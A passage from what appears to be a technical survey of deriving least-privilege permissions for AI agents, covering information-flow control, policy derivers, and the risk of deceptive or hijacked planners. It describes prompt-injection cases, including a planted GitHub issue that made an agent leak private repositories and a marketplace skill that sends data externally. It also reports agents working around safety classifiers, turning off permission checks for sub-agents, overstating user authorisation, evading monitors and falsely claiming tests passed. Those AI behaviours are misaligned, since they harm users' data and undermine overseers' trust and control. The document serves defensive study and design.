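The intersection rule checks each permission separately, so it cannot prevent dangerous pairs such as reading files and making web requests, which Noyan's rules forbid. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

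*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies a particularly dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. GitHub's MCP server provided all three, and a planted issue reportedly exploited them to get an agent to publish private repositories.

Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working unsupervised may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

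- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's version covers more than theft, since property C includes actions such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three properties must have human approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles one for web browsers. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the browser rule as forbidding the combination of untrusted data, unsafe implementation and high privilege.

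An email assistant that reads every message, searches the inbox and sends replies has all three properties. Its developer could remove A by accepting messages only from trusted senders, or B by keeping the assistant away from real private data. The developer could restrict C by allowing replies only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent ordinary mistakes, and that a user might approve a dangerous draft without reading it.

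### Remembering what a session has read

Limits on combinations cannot depend only on the permissions an agent holds now. Suppose the coding assistant gives up each permission before it gets the next:

| Step | Permission held now | What the session now combines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a settings file in private repository B | Read B | Private data |
| 2. Read public issues in A | Read issues in A | Private data and untrusted text |
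| 3. Ask to push to A, which is public | None until approved | Private data, untrusted text and, if approved, a way to publish |

The assistant never holds all three kinds of access at once, so a check of its current permissions would find nothing wrong. But withdrawing read access does not remove what the assistant has already read. The settings and the issues are still in its prompt at step three, and a planted issue could contain an instruction to publish the settings.

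An enforcer can, however, take away an agent's ability to send data. Meta therefore allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems, as long as it loses the ability to communicate externally before it switches.

Schneider and colleagues give each session a sensitivity level, C. When the agent reads a resource with level r, the system sets

C ← max(C, r).

The level can rise but never fall during the session. In one example, an agent reads public documents, queries confidential salary data and then tries to upload a file to an outside cloud service. The system blocks the upload and ends the session.

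This record has to be outside the model, where an injected instruction cannot change it. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps it in the enforcement layer, so the system can still recognise sensitive data when a different agent tries to send it. An agent might also send data before every enforcer has received the new restriction, so Cloudflare's design holds back protected data until all the enforcers have confirmed the change.

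Silverlock illustrates this with a nightly job in which an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's accounts. The agent can contact the processor's support desk at first, but it loses that permission before it receives the report. When a planted note tells the agent to attach the account history to a support case, the system blocks the attempt. The agent can still post its result to the finance channel, but only as a status and totals, with no free text.

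A rule that checks only an agent's most recent input would be easier to evade. For example, a sample rule in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) requires an agent whose most recent input was untrusted to get the user's confirmation before reading confidential data. As worded, the rule would stop applying after a single trusted input, even with the attacker's text still in the prompt.

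A system can also erase the agent's context and the record together. SEAgent does this after each round of conversation, then restores only the relevant earlier messages, along with their origins. If it erased only the record, an instruction to misuse the user's next request could survive in the context unnoticed.

### Tracking information more exactly

A session-wide restriction is crude, because one sensitive document blocks every later upload, even of unrelated files. Information-flow control labels individual pieces of data instead. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that tracks who may read each piece and whether it comes from a trusted source. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

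FIDES's two basic rules let an agent take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision, and send information only to people entitled to read it. To keep untrusted text from influencing the model, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then forward an email without reading it, or have an isolated model summarise it. This resembles CaMeL, but FIDES does not require a complete plan at the start.

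If the next step depends on the email, the isolated model can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the sender wants a meeting. The policy may let the main model see the answer, because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack. The basic agent used one label for its whole conversation, so any untrusted text it read restricted its later actions.

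| Task suite | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

When the rules were enforced, neither agent violated them under attack, by the researchers' own count. FIDES usually recovered part of the work that the coarser tracking had blocked. Travel was the exception, because its rules let many tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

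Better models will not make every blocked task possible, because some banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid. FIDES also does not fully protect private data, since someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something about the data behind those choices.

### Too strict or too loose

The main objection to fixed limits is that they either block real work or still allow a wide range of actions. Schneider and colleagues checked combinations of 16 security policies governing 32 tools. Their default setting blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three, while a looser setting blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These figures cover possible combinations rather than those real tasks need, so they do not show how much work would fail. But the default setting would prevent an agent from using email together with any tool governed by a different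 policy, which would rule out many ordinary office tasks. Noyan's combination rules also mostly blocked legitimate work.

Looser limits have the opposite problem of allowing more than a task needs. Limiting the coding assistant to the web project's four repositories would cut its permissions from 1,500 to 120, but the issue summary needs only two. The same limit would still block a repair that depended on a fifth repository.

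Sharma and colleagues, who developed PAuth, separate two layers of control. Access control sets limits that apply to every task, such as a maximum of $500 per payment. Authorization determines what the agent may do for the present task, such as paying exactly $100. They regard the layers as independent, so PAuth can authorize the exact payment while a separate system enforces the limit.

This answers much of the objection. The fixed limit does not have to describe any particular task, so it can be loose enough for ordinary work, while the derived permissions can be narrow. If the deriver makes a mistake, the fixed limit restricts the damage, although a limit on each payment does not prevent many payments.

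The division does not help when a legitimate task needs a forbidden combination. If the coding assistant has read public issues, needs private settings from repository B to repair the build, and must push the repair to public repository A, even a perfect deriver would give it all three dangerous properties. A new session would not avoid the problem if the assistant carried the settings into it. Under Meta's rule, a person or another reliable check would have to approve the change before the push. By the time the assistant opened a pull request, the settings could already be public.

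## How overly broad derived permissions fail

Loose fixed limits protect well only if the permissions derived within them are narrow. Every deriver tested so far grants too much for some tasks, ranging from one unneeded action to access to every storage bucket in an account. Whether a deriver is exact enough to be useful depends more on which extra permissions it grants than on how many, because only some of them would help an attacker, and a single one can be enough for an attack.

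### The GitHub demonstration

The planted issue in the coding assistant's example has a real counterpart. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how researchers at a security company attacked a demonstration account, which had a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories of personal information. Nobody lost real data. The attack worked as follows:

1. The researchers posted an issue in the public repository, as anyone on GitHub could. The text, which Willison (2025) quotes, complained that the project's author was not widely recognised and gave instructions to fix this, starting with reading the README files of the author's repositories.
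2. The user asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub's MCP server, to look at the open issues in the public repository.
3. The agent read the planted issue and followed it. Its credential also covered the private repositories, so GitHub returned their contents.
4. The agent opened a pull request in the public repository that included the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Anyone could read it.

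The app asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". GitHub's server had no bug to fix, because the credential permitted every call. The leak needed both access to private data and a way to publish it, so removing either would have stopped it.

| Token | Reads private repositories | Writes to the public repository | Effect of the planted issue |
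|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, with "repo" scope | Yes | Yes | The agent publishes private data |
| Read access to all repositories | Yes | No | The model receives private data but cannot publish it through GitHub |
| Read and write access to the public repository only | No | Yes | The agent can post but has no private repository to copy from |
| Read access to the public repository only | No | No | The agent can do neither |

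Parkinson and colleagues point out that the token in the last row would have prevented the attack. A deriver could also have prevented it with a less precise grant. If it had allowed all 30 single-repository tools on repository A for the issue summary, the over-grant would have been 28 permissions, compared with 1,498 for the classic token. An attacker could still have used those 28 to damage A, but could not have reached the other 49 repositories.

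Invariant Labs recommends a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also block a build repair in repository A that depends on a file in repository B. GitHub later began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This scan blocks a common way of stealing credentials, but it would probably miss a salary or a plan to move abroad.

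### The Capital One breach

In 2019, an intruder copied personal data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from Capital One, a US bank that stored its data on AWS. A misconfigured web firewall let the intruder obtain temporary credentials for the firewall's role. According to the criminal complaint, the intruder used that role to list more than 700 storage folders and copy files from some of them.

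A firewall filters web traffic, which does not normally require reading customers' credit card applications. If the role had allowed only that work, the same intrusion would have exposed little or no customer data. According to the complaint, the role also did not ordinarily list storage buckets, so a policy based on its past use would probably not have allowed it to.

Although people set up this role rather than a deriver, a derived policy that lets a program read every bucket creates the same danger. The program may work normally for years before anyone exploits that access.

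### Requests and resources without enough detail

If a tool that derives permissions cannot determine which resource a program will use, it may allow access to all of them. For example, IAM Policy Autopilot let a function upload to any bucket, although the function needed only one. Even when the resource is known, the available permissions may be broader than the task requires, as with Noyan's single permission to read a database.

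*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies both kinds of imprecision in agents that use websites through a browser. Rules about clicks would be of little use for these agents, because one click may open an email and another may delete it. ceLLMate therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to the website. The site's developers publish a list that matches requests to actions, such as viewing a cart or placing an order, and they or another trusted party write a menu of policies for those actions. A language model then chooses from this menu the smallest set of policies that should suffice for the user's task, and the user confirms the choice before the agent starts.

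A derived policy can be only as precise as the set of permissions it draws on. In an example from Meng and colleagues, a policy that allows purchases under $50 would let an agent buy two carts of goods at $49 each, though an optional counter can limit the agent to one purchase. Their sample policy for Amazon also uses wildcards, allowing requests to any address under an advertising domain because Amazon's pages load material from outside servers.

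The vaguer a request is, the more the model has to guess. ceLLMate requires the user to name the website, so it should refuse "purchase a coffee maker". For requests that named no site, the three models tested correctly returned no site in 96% to 99% of cases. Most errors were guesses from keywords. For example, models often chose sony.com when asked to post a question on the product page of a Sony television. A refusal only makes the user reword the request, but a wrong guess could give the agent access to a site the user never meant, unless the user notices the mistake when confirming.

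Meng and colleagues then tested the choice of policies on 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks. The models chose exactly the right set for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. Their mistakes went in both directions:

- **Too broad:** When asked to create a GitHub repository, a model could add permissions for optional settings that the user had not mentioned.
- **Too narrow:** When asked to create a board on a shopping site and then rename it, a model allowed only its creation.
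- **Both at once:** When asked to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, a model allowed adding it to the shopping cart instead.

These accuracy figures count all such mistakes equally, although their effects differ. The tasks were also easier than many real requests, because the researchers had rewritten them to state their limits clearly and each involved only one site. GPT-5.1 chose correctly for 96.6% of the shopping tasks. If its errors on different sites were independent, it would get every policy right in only about 90% of tasks involving three such sites.

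Sometimes there is no single best permission for a deriver to choose. Suppose a task needs operation x, and a service offers one scope that allows x and y and another that allows x and z. Either is sufficient and neither contains the other, so least privilege does not determine which to grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this problem in 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and in 3.2% of tasks for Google's services. It recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, who could judge whether an attacker would do more harm with y or z.

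### Steps that the task does not need

Even a deriver that grants only the permissions a plan needs will grant too much if the plan contains unnecessary steps. Those steps can come from a skill, a reusable package of instructions and scripts for a kind of work. Many skills come from public marketplaces, and an agent that uses one tends to follow its steps.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work", which records and charts periods of concentrated work. If a user asks for the last seven days, the agent needs only to read local records and produce the chart. The skill also tells it to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect and send network settings and command history. A deriver that took permissions from this plan would allow all of these actions.

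SkillScope removes such steps to test whether they are necessary. It maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, generates requests that would trigger a suspicious action, and runs each request with and without that action. It classifies the action as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. Language models make both judgements. On 200 skills that people had labelled, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged six of the other 100.

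Wu and colleagues then applied SkillScope to 68,312 public skills and found excessive actions in 6,590, or about 10%. In 84% of these, at least some of the excess came from the written instructions rather than the code, so analyzing only the code would miss much of the problem.

Deleting the excessive actions left agents able to complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. An action that is unnecessary for one request may be essential for another, such as a request to send the report to Telegram. Wu and colleagues instead rewrote the skills so that the agent takes such an action only when the request calls for it. Agents could then complete all 249 tasks, and the number of excessive actions fell by 89%. However, the model itself interprets these conditions, and some excessive actions remained because agents overlooked them. Blocking a hijacked agent would still require an enforcer outside the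 model.

*Aletheia* (2026) applies a similar test to the permissions that a repository's rules request for coding agents. For each permission, it runs a task once with all the requested permissions and once without that one. The agent receives the same instructions both times, so only its access changes.

Testing whether a permission is needed by removing it can mislead when two permissions can substitute for each other. If the coding assistant can repair a file with either of two tools, each tool's permission looks unnecessary when removed alone, but removing both would make the repair impossible.

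### Access that the policy does not show

Some grants look narrow because the policy doesn't list everything the agent can do. One cause is a permission that lets its holder gain others. On AWS, for example, a user who may create small programs and pass any role to them can give a program an administrator's role and have it do whatever an administrator may do. The Terraform policy that let its holder assign any role to the S3 service carried a warning for a similar reason.

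Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate on GitLab, a code-hosting service, against attacks that included creating access tokens, registering an attacker's login key and adding the attacker as a collaborator. A key registered this way would keep working after the agent's own access expired, so a time limit on the agent would not end the attacker's access. ceLLMate blocked these attacks because the user's tasks required only reading and writing issues.

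A deriver can also easily miss credentials held inside tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must change one employee's manager. One available tool makes the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks and records. Another uses master credentials to update every corporate directory at once. A policy might list each as permission to call one tool, but the second involves far more authority. If the deriver counts only the calls, it has no basis for choosing the safer tool.

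The remaining cause is access that lasts too long. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that has to copy a timeout setting from one source file into another. The agent needs the second file for only part of the work, but an ordinary list of allowed files would keep it accessible for the whole run. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access to the second file when the agent reaches the stage that needs it and withdraws access when that stage ends. It also denies access to a packaging note that looks relevant but that the task does not need. By contrast, GitHub allows classic tokens with no expiration date, so a token created for one afternoon's work may still be valid years later.

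### Agents that choose more powerful tools

Permissions derived from an agent's plan also reflect the agent's choice of tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the 544-scenario test cited in the proposal for elastic least privilege. Each simulated scenario offered three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

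Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool with a standard one still untried in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The problem got worse when standard tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool in five scenarios immediately, in 13 after one standard tool failed, and in 35 after two failed.

In the later tests by Parkinson and colleagues, models called a powerful tool first in at most 13% of scenarios. Permissions derived from a plan written before anything goes wrong may therefore be less excessive than those requested during the work. With just-in-time elevation, models make many of their requests when they are most inclined to ask for too much.

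General safety training did not reliably reduce agents' use of unnecessarily powerful tools. When Yang and colleagues trained agents to refuse harmful requests, one model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training agents to use only the privileges they need worked better, reducing this rate of tool use for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss of general ability. The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the improvement might be smaller in real work.

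Parkinson and colleagues tried cheaper measures on eight models. They added a label to each tool's description, giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10, or told the model to follow least privilege, or did both. This begins to answer whether planners would respond to the prices in elastic least privilege, although nothing here enforced a budget. The results for one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, show the pattern:

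| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every standard one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate of premature use but mostly delayed it. The model tried each standard tool once, then used a powerful one, although retrying a standard tool would have succeeded. The instruction was to retry at the same privilege level, which probably explains much of the difference. Labels about response time did not reduce premature use in any of the eight models, so the privilege information itself had an effect.

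These measures cannot replace an enforcer, because even with both, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. The labels still worked on two small models when 30% of the label values were random, which suggests that models can follow incorrect labels too. An attacker who could edit tool descriptions might therefore get a model to choose a dangerous tool by mislabeling it.

### What a fair evaluation would measure

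An agent can also have a low rate of excess access because it fails to do the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without extra information, because it usually stopped after each standard tool had failed once. Stopping may be the right response to a real fault, but an evaluation has to record the work left undone as well as the risk avoided. Taking four measurements on the same tasks would allow a fair comparison.

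Planted instructions are a weak test of permissions if the model would have ignored them anyway. When Meng and colleagues reran an existing benchmark for browser agents, its attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against one model and less than 7% against the others. They therefore wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attackers' goals directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. But every script needed an action that the policy excluded. A fair test would also include attacks that use only permitted actions, such as posting private data in a comment that the agent is allowed to write.

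To measure false denials, evaluators should include some tasks whose permission needs emerge during the work, since Progent did well on fixed tasks and badly on changing ones. They should count refusals by the model as well as by the enforcer. *SudoBench* (2026) tests whether models use information about who may do what. It supports letting the enforcer handle denials that a program can check, and concludes that training must reduce models' failures on requests that the user is authorised to make.

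**User burden** includes the number of approvals, the time each takes, and how often users must reword a request. Evaluators should also plant some dangerous requests among the approvals, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and record how many of the planted requests users reject.

In a test of 11 page loads, ceLLMate raised the total time from 13.9 seconds to between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds (7% to 15%), depending on the length of the site's list of actions. These figures exclude the time the language model takes to choose the policies. Waiting for a person's approval could add hours, so evaluators should report the longest delays as well as the average.

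## When the declared plan is wrong or deceptive

Even a perfectly precise deriver can grant dangerous permissions, because precision only means that the permissions match the description it received. That description can be misleading for five reasons. The agent may make an honest mistake in its plan, or the user may word the request badly. An attacker may alter the task description before the deriver reads it, or plant text that takes over the planning model once it starts work. Even without an attacker, the model may state a harmless plan while pursuing another aim.

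What derivation still guarantees depends mostly on whether the agent can influence the deriver's input.

### Permissions from the plan and from the task

Suppose the deriver computes permissions D(p) from a plan p that the agent writes. A person or program first checks the plan against the task, and Q is the set of plans that would pass. If U is again the set of permissions the user holds and K the agent's ceiling, an agent that declares a plan p from Q receives

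E(p) = U ∩ K ∩ D(p).

Because the agent chooses p, a deceptive agent can obtain E(p) for any plan p in Q. If it can also revise its plan while working, it can collect the permissions of every plan in Q. Security therefore depends on the acceptance check and the ceiling.

If the deriver instead works only from the user's task t, the agent receives

E = U ∩ K ∩ D(t).

The plan does not appear in this expression, so nothing the agent declares can change the result.

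Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the open issues in repository A, but the assistant is trying to read the private code in repository B. The reviewer accepts any plan whose steps seem related to the issues, and the permission ceiling allows reading B but not deleting A.

| Declared plan | Reviewer's decision | Permissions derived from the plan | Permissions derived from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
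| List the open issues and read each one | Accept | List and read issues in A | List and read issues in A |
| Also read B's code to see which faults are already fixed | Accept | List and read issues in A; read B | List and read issues in A |
| Also delete A afterwards | Reject | None | List and read issues in A |

When its permissions are derived from its plan, the assistant gets access to the code by declaring that it needs to see which faults are fixed. Deriving them from the task instead gives it the same two permissions whatever it declares. The ceiling would prevent the deletion even if a careless reviewer accepted it.

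The protection from D(t) also restricts an honest assistant, which cannot finish the build repair if the repair turns out to need the settings file in B. If the assistant may then ask for more access, the extra permissions again depend on its own account of what it needs. Permissions also depend on an agent's account when it delegates work to a sub-agent. The agent writes the sub-agent's task, so a deriver that treats this text as a user's request is deriving permissions from an agent's plan.

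### How enforcement makes a plan binding

Without an enforcer, an agent can declare one thing and do another at no cost. An enforcer that blocks everything outside the plan turns the declaration into a commitment. Let H be the permissions that some harmful goal requires. The agent can reach that goal under a single plan only if

H ⊆ E(p) for some p in Q.

To delete A, the assistant must either include the deletion in its plan, where the reviewer can see it, or leave it out, in which case the enforcer blocks it. Lying about the plan therefore helps only if the harmful act fits a plausible plan. Reading B's code fits a plan to summarise issues, because programmers often compare issues with code, but deleting a repository does not. A system that only records departures from the plan does not hold the assistant to it, so an undeclared deletion would still go ahead.

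The commitment also protects against text that the agent reads after the reviewer approves its plan. A planted issue can change what the model tries to do next, but the enforcer still applies the approved plan until the system accepts a new one.

| What goes wrong | Permissions derived from an enforced plan | Permissions derived from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake in the plan | The agent can do only what the mistaken plan requires | The mistake adds no permissions |
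| Badly worded request | The user may notice the misunderstanding in the plan | The misunderstanding goes straight into the policy |
| Altered task description | The plan probably follows the altered task, within the ceiling | The deriver grants what the altered task needs, within the ceiling |
| Planner taken over by hostile text | The approved plan still binds it, but any revision is suspect | The original grant still binds it |
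| Deceptive model | It can obtain the permissions of any plan that passes the check | It gets the same permissions as an honest model |

### Harm within a correct grant

Neither method prevents harm that needs no extra permission. An assistant that can only list and read the issues in A could still leave a report of a serious security flaw out of its summary. An assistant repairing the build must be able to push to A, so it could remove the failing test to make the build pass, or introduce a new weakness along with the fix. In both cases the grant equals N, the set of permissions the task needs, so the over-grant is zero.

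Exact authorisation, as in PAuth, removes some of these possibilities when the task specifies every argument, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. It can't do this for a summary or a repair, because the user has left the agent to choose the content.

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define a condition φ(prompt, context, result) that is true when a result is correct, useful and harmless for a given request. They stress that nobody can implement φ as a program. A permission check determines only whether the agent may perform an operation on a resource, which is much easier, but a result can pass that check and still fail φ.

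### Honest mistakes and badly worded requests

Agents make many planning mistakes without any deception. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checked agents' actions against a formal model of each task, which specified the conditions that had to hold before each action. An attempt ended if the agent took an action whose conditions did not hold, and most failed attempts ended this way. The agents had tools for inspecting their surroundings and tools for changing them, and they used the tools for making changes far more often. Agents with an added critic or a memory of past errors did no better than a basic agent.

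Derived permissions limit the damage from mistakes in the plan but do not correct them. If the assistant's plan names the wrong branch, the deriver grants access to it. Even after the assistant discovers the error, the enforcer blocks access to the correct branch until the system accepts a revised plan.

The agents in that test also rarely recognised that a goal was unachievable. This matters because an agent that cannot finish its task may look for access beyond it. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. According to the launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, OpenAI cautions in its safety documentation that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.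 An enforcer would refuse access to the unauthorised target however the model behaved.

Holding agents to a plan may also help them succeed. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their declared plans, and also tested software that made each agent follow the structure it had chosen. Success rose from 48% to 92% on a benchmark of simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. The best method for the household tasks ran several plans separately and kept the most promising attempt, so the extra attempts may explain part of that gain. An agent working on live systems cannot always try several plans and discard the failures.

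When a request is badly worded, the agent's plan can be more useful than the user's words. Suppose a developer asks the assistant to "delete the old branches in A", meaning those whose changes are already in the main code, but several old branches contain unfinished work. A deriver that uses only the request will allow the assistant to delete branches in A, and an assistant that takes the request literally may delete all the old ones. A plan that lists the branches by name gives the developer a chance to spot the misunderstanding, but only if the plan has enough detail and the developer reads it.

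### Altered task descriptions

A system that derives permissions only from the task description has no protection of its own if an attacker alters that description, as Noyan warned about the permission classifier. An attacker could also wait for a highly privileged user to submit a task, because that user's request would justify more access.

The fixed limits would then prevent only a little of the risk. In Noyan's hypothetical bypass of the classifier, the department ceiling would let an Engineering agent hold 26 of the 31 risk points, and the rules on forbidden combinations would reduce that to 23. With the whole system working, an agent held just under 5 points per task on average.

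A signature on the task, as in PAuth, would reveal changes made after signing, but it would not reveal an attacker's text that the user had pasted in beforehand.

A claim of permission inside the task is even less trustworthy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. If a bug report contains the sentence "the owner has approved access to B", a deriver should check that claim against the owner's records, because otherwise anyone who can write a bug report could approve access.

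### A planner taken over during the work

Current models usually resist instructions planted in the material they read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of such attacks in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. About one attack in 480 still succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The permissions derived from the plan determine how much the attacker gains from a successful attack.

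In Conseca, a planted email that takes over the planner cannot change the policy, because the model that writes the policy never reads the email. But Villa and colleagues argue that a compromised planner could combine actions that each look harmless into a sequence that serves the attacker. The planner has access to much of the information used to write the policy, so it may be able to predict which actions the enforcer will allow.

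This criticism follows from checking actions one at a time. The enforcer guarantees that the policy allows each action, but not that the whole sequence is acceptable. Villa and colleagues' paper contains formal definitions and a theorem, but they make this point only in prose and did not attack a running system. We therefore do not know how often a real planner could exploit the weakness. The principle is still sound, and Tsai and Bagdasarian had already acknowledged this limit. Their threat model also assumed a benevolent agent that might make mistakes, which excludes a planner that deliberately works around the policy.

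One proposal is to extend policies to sequences of actions, for example by letting an agent answer an email only if the sender asked for a reply. Such rules are hard to write because a task can unfold in very many ways and has no fixed limit on its length.

Villa and colleagues also object that Conseca defends one language model with another, which may be open to the same attacks. This objection is less convincing, because an attacker would have to attack Conseca's policy model through the request or the trusted context.

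### Whether models do what they say

Recent evidence suggests that models are quite reliable when they state their next action, less reliable when they describe what they will do over a long task, and least reliable when they explain their reasons. This is better than the most dangerous case, in which nobody could rely on any plan a deceptive model wrote.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested whether language models playing Texas Hold'em in a simulator acted on their stated decisions. Some had to write a decision, such as "call" or "raise", before acting. The action contradicted that decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang's software guessed the decision from free text, the apparent rate was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Most of that difference was measurement error, because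 a player's reasoning often mentions several options before choosing one.

The larger problem was that Haiku's decisions did not always follow from its reasoning. Wang asked Haiku to estimate its chance of winning, restate the betting rule, and then decide. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance at 42%, above the threshold of about 22% for raising, but only called. About a third of the errors that Wang could interpret were of this kind, and nearly all of these were more cautious than the rule required. Instructing Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

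A deriver should therefore use structured steps as input, each naming an operation and a resource, and give little weight to the agent's explanation. But the poker players had no reason to hide their next move from the experimenter, and each stated decision covered only one action. A low error rate under these conditions does not show that a model would reveal a harmful plan.

Longer tasks give agents more opportunity to change course. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real sessions in which developers used coding agents. They could compare a stated plan with the log of executed actions in 2,646 of them. They sorted both into six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

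Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|,

where P here is the planned sequence, L is the log, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order. If a plan is to read, write and then run something, and the agent reads, runs and then writes, the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or one third.

On average, divergence was 0.36 and agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps. Abandoned steps matter more for permissions than reordered ones, because a system that derived permissions from these plans would have granted some that the agents never used.

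Departing from the plan was usually not a sign of bad work, since developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan. A system that punished every departure would therefore interrupt a lot of ordinary work, and it could not identify deception from departures alone.

The agents' final reports were a worse guide to their actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports mentioned only 9.4% of the actions. Some brevity is unavoidable, but it is more worrying that when an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. In one report, an agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files. In another, an agent claimed to have created a pull request when it had not. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not conclude from this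 that the agents intended to deceive. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the sessions, so other agents may differ.

An agent's reasons are harder to check because no log records them. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and reasons for using tools may be plausible justifications produced afterward rather than the causes of their actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a study in which models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. It also looks for cases where a model identifies a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. A reviewer who approved a plan because its reasoning sounded careful would be relying on weak evidence.

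### Evidence of deception from the laboratories

The laboratories' own monitoring suggests that serious deception is rare in ordinary use. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases it launched sub-agents with permission checks turned off. All these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception.

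The 0.01% figure is per completion, which is a single response, and one task can involve hundreds of completions, so the rate per task could be considerably higher. The figure also includes only cases that the monitoring caught. In those cases, a deriver that accepted the model's account of its authority would have granted permissions the user had not approved, even if the model was trying to help the user.

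OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and flagged GPT-6 Astra for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning was less informative and less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing hidden side tasks, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

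These tests measure what models can do when instructed, so they do not show that the models deceive users in normal work. They do weaken the case for judging a plan by its accompanying reasoning. A model may behave better on average, yet a reviewer reading its text may get less warning when it misbehaves.

### Checking the plan against other evidence

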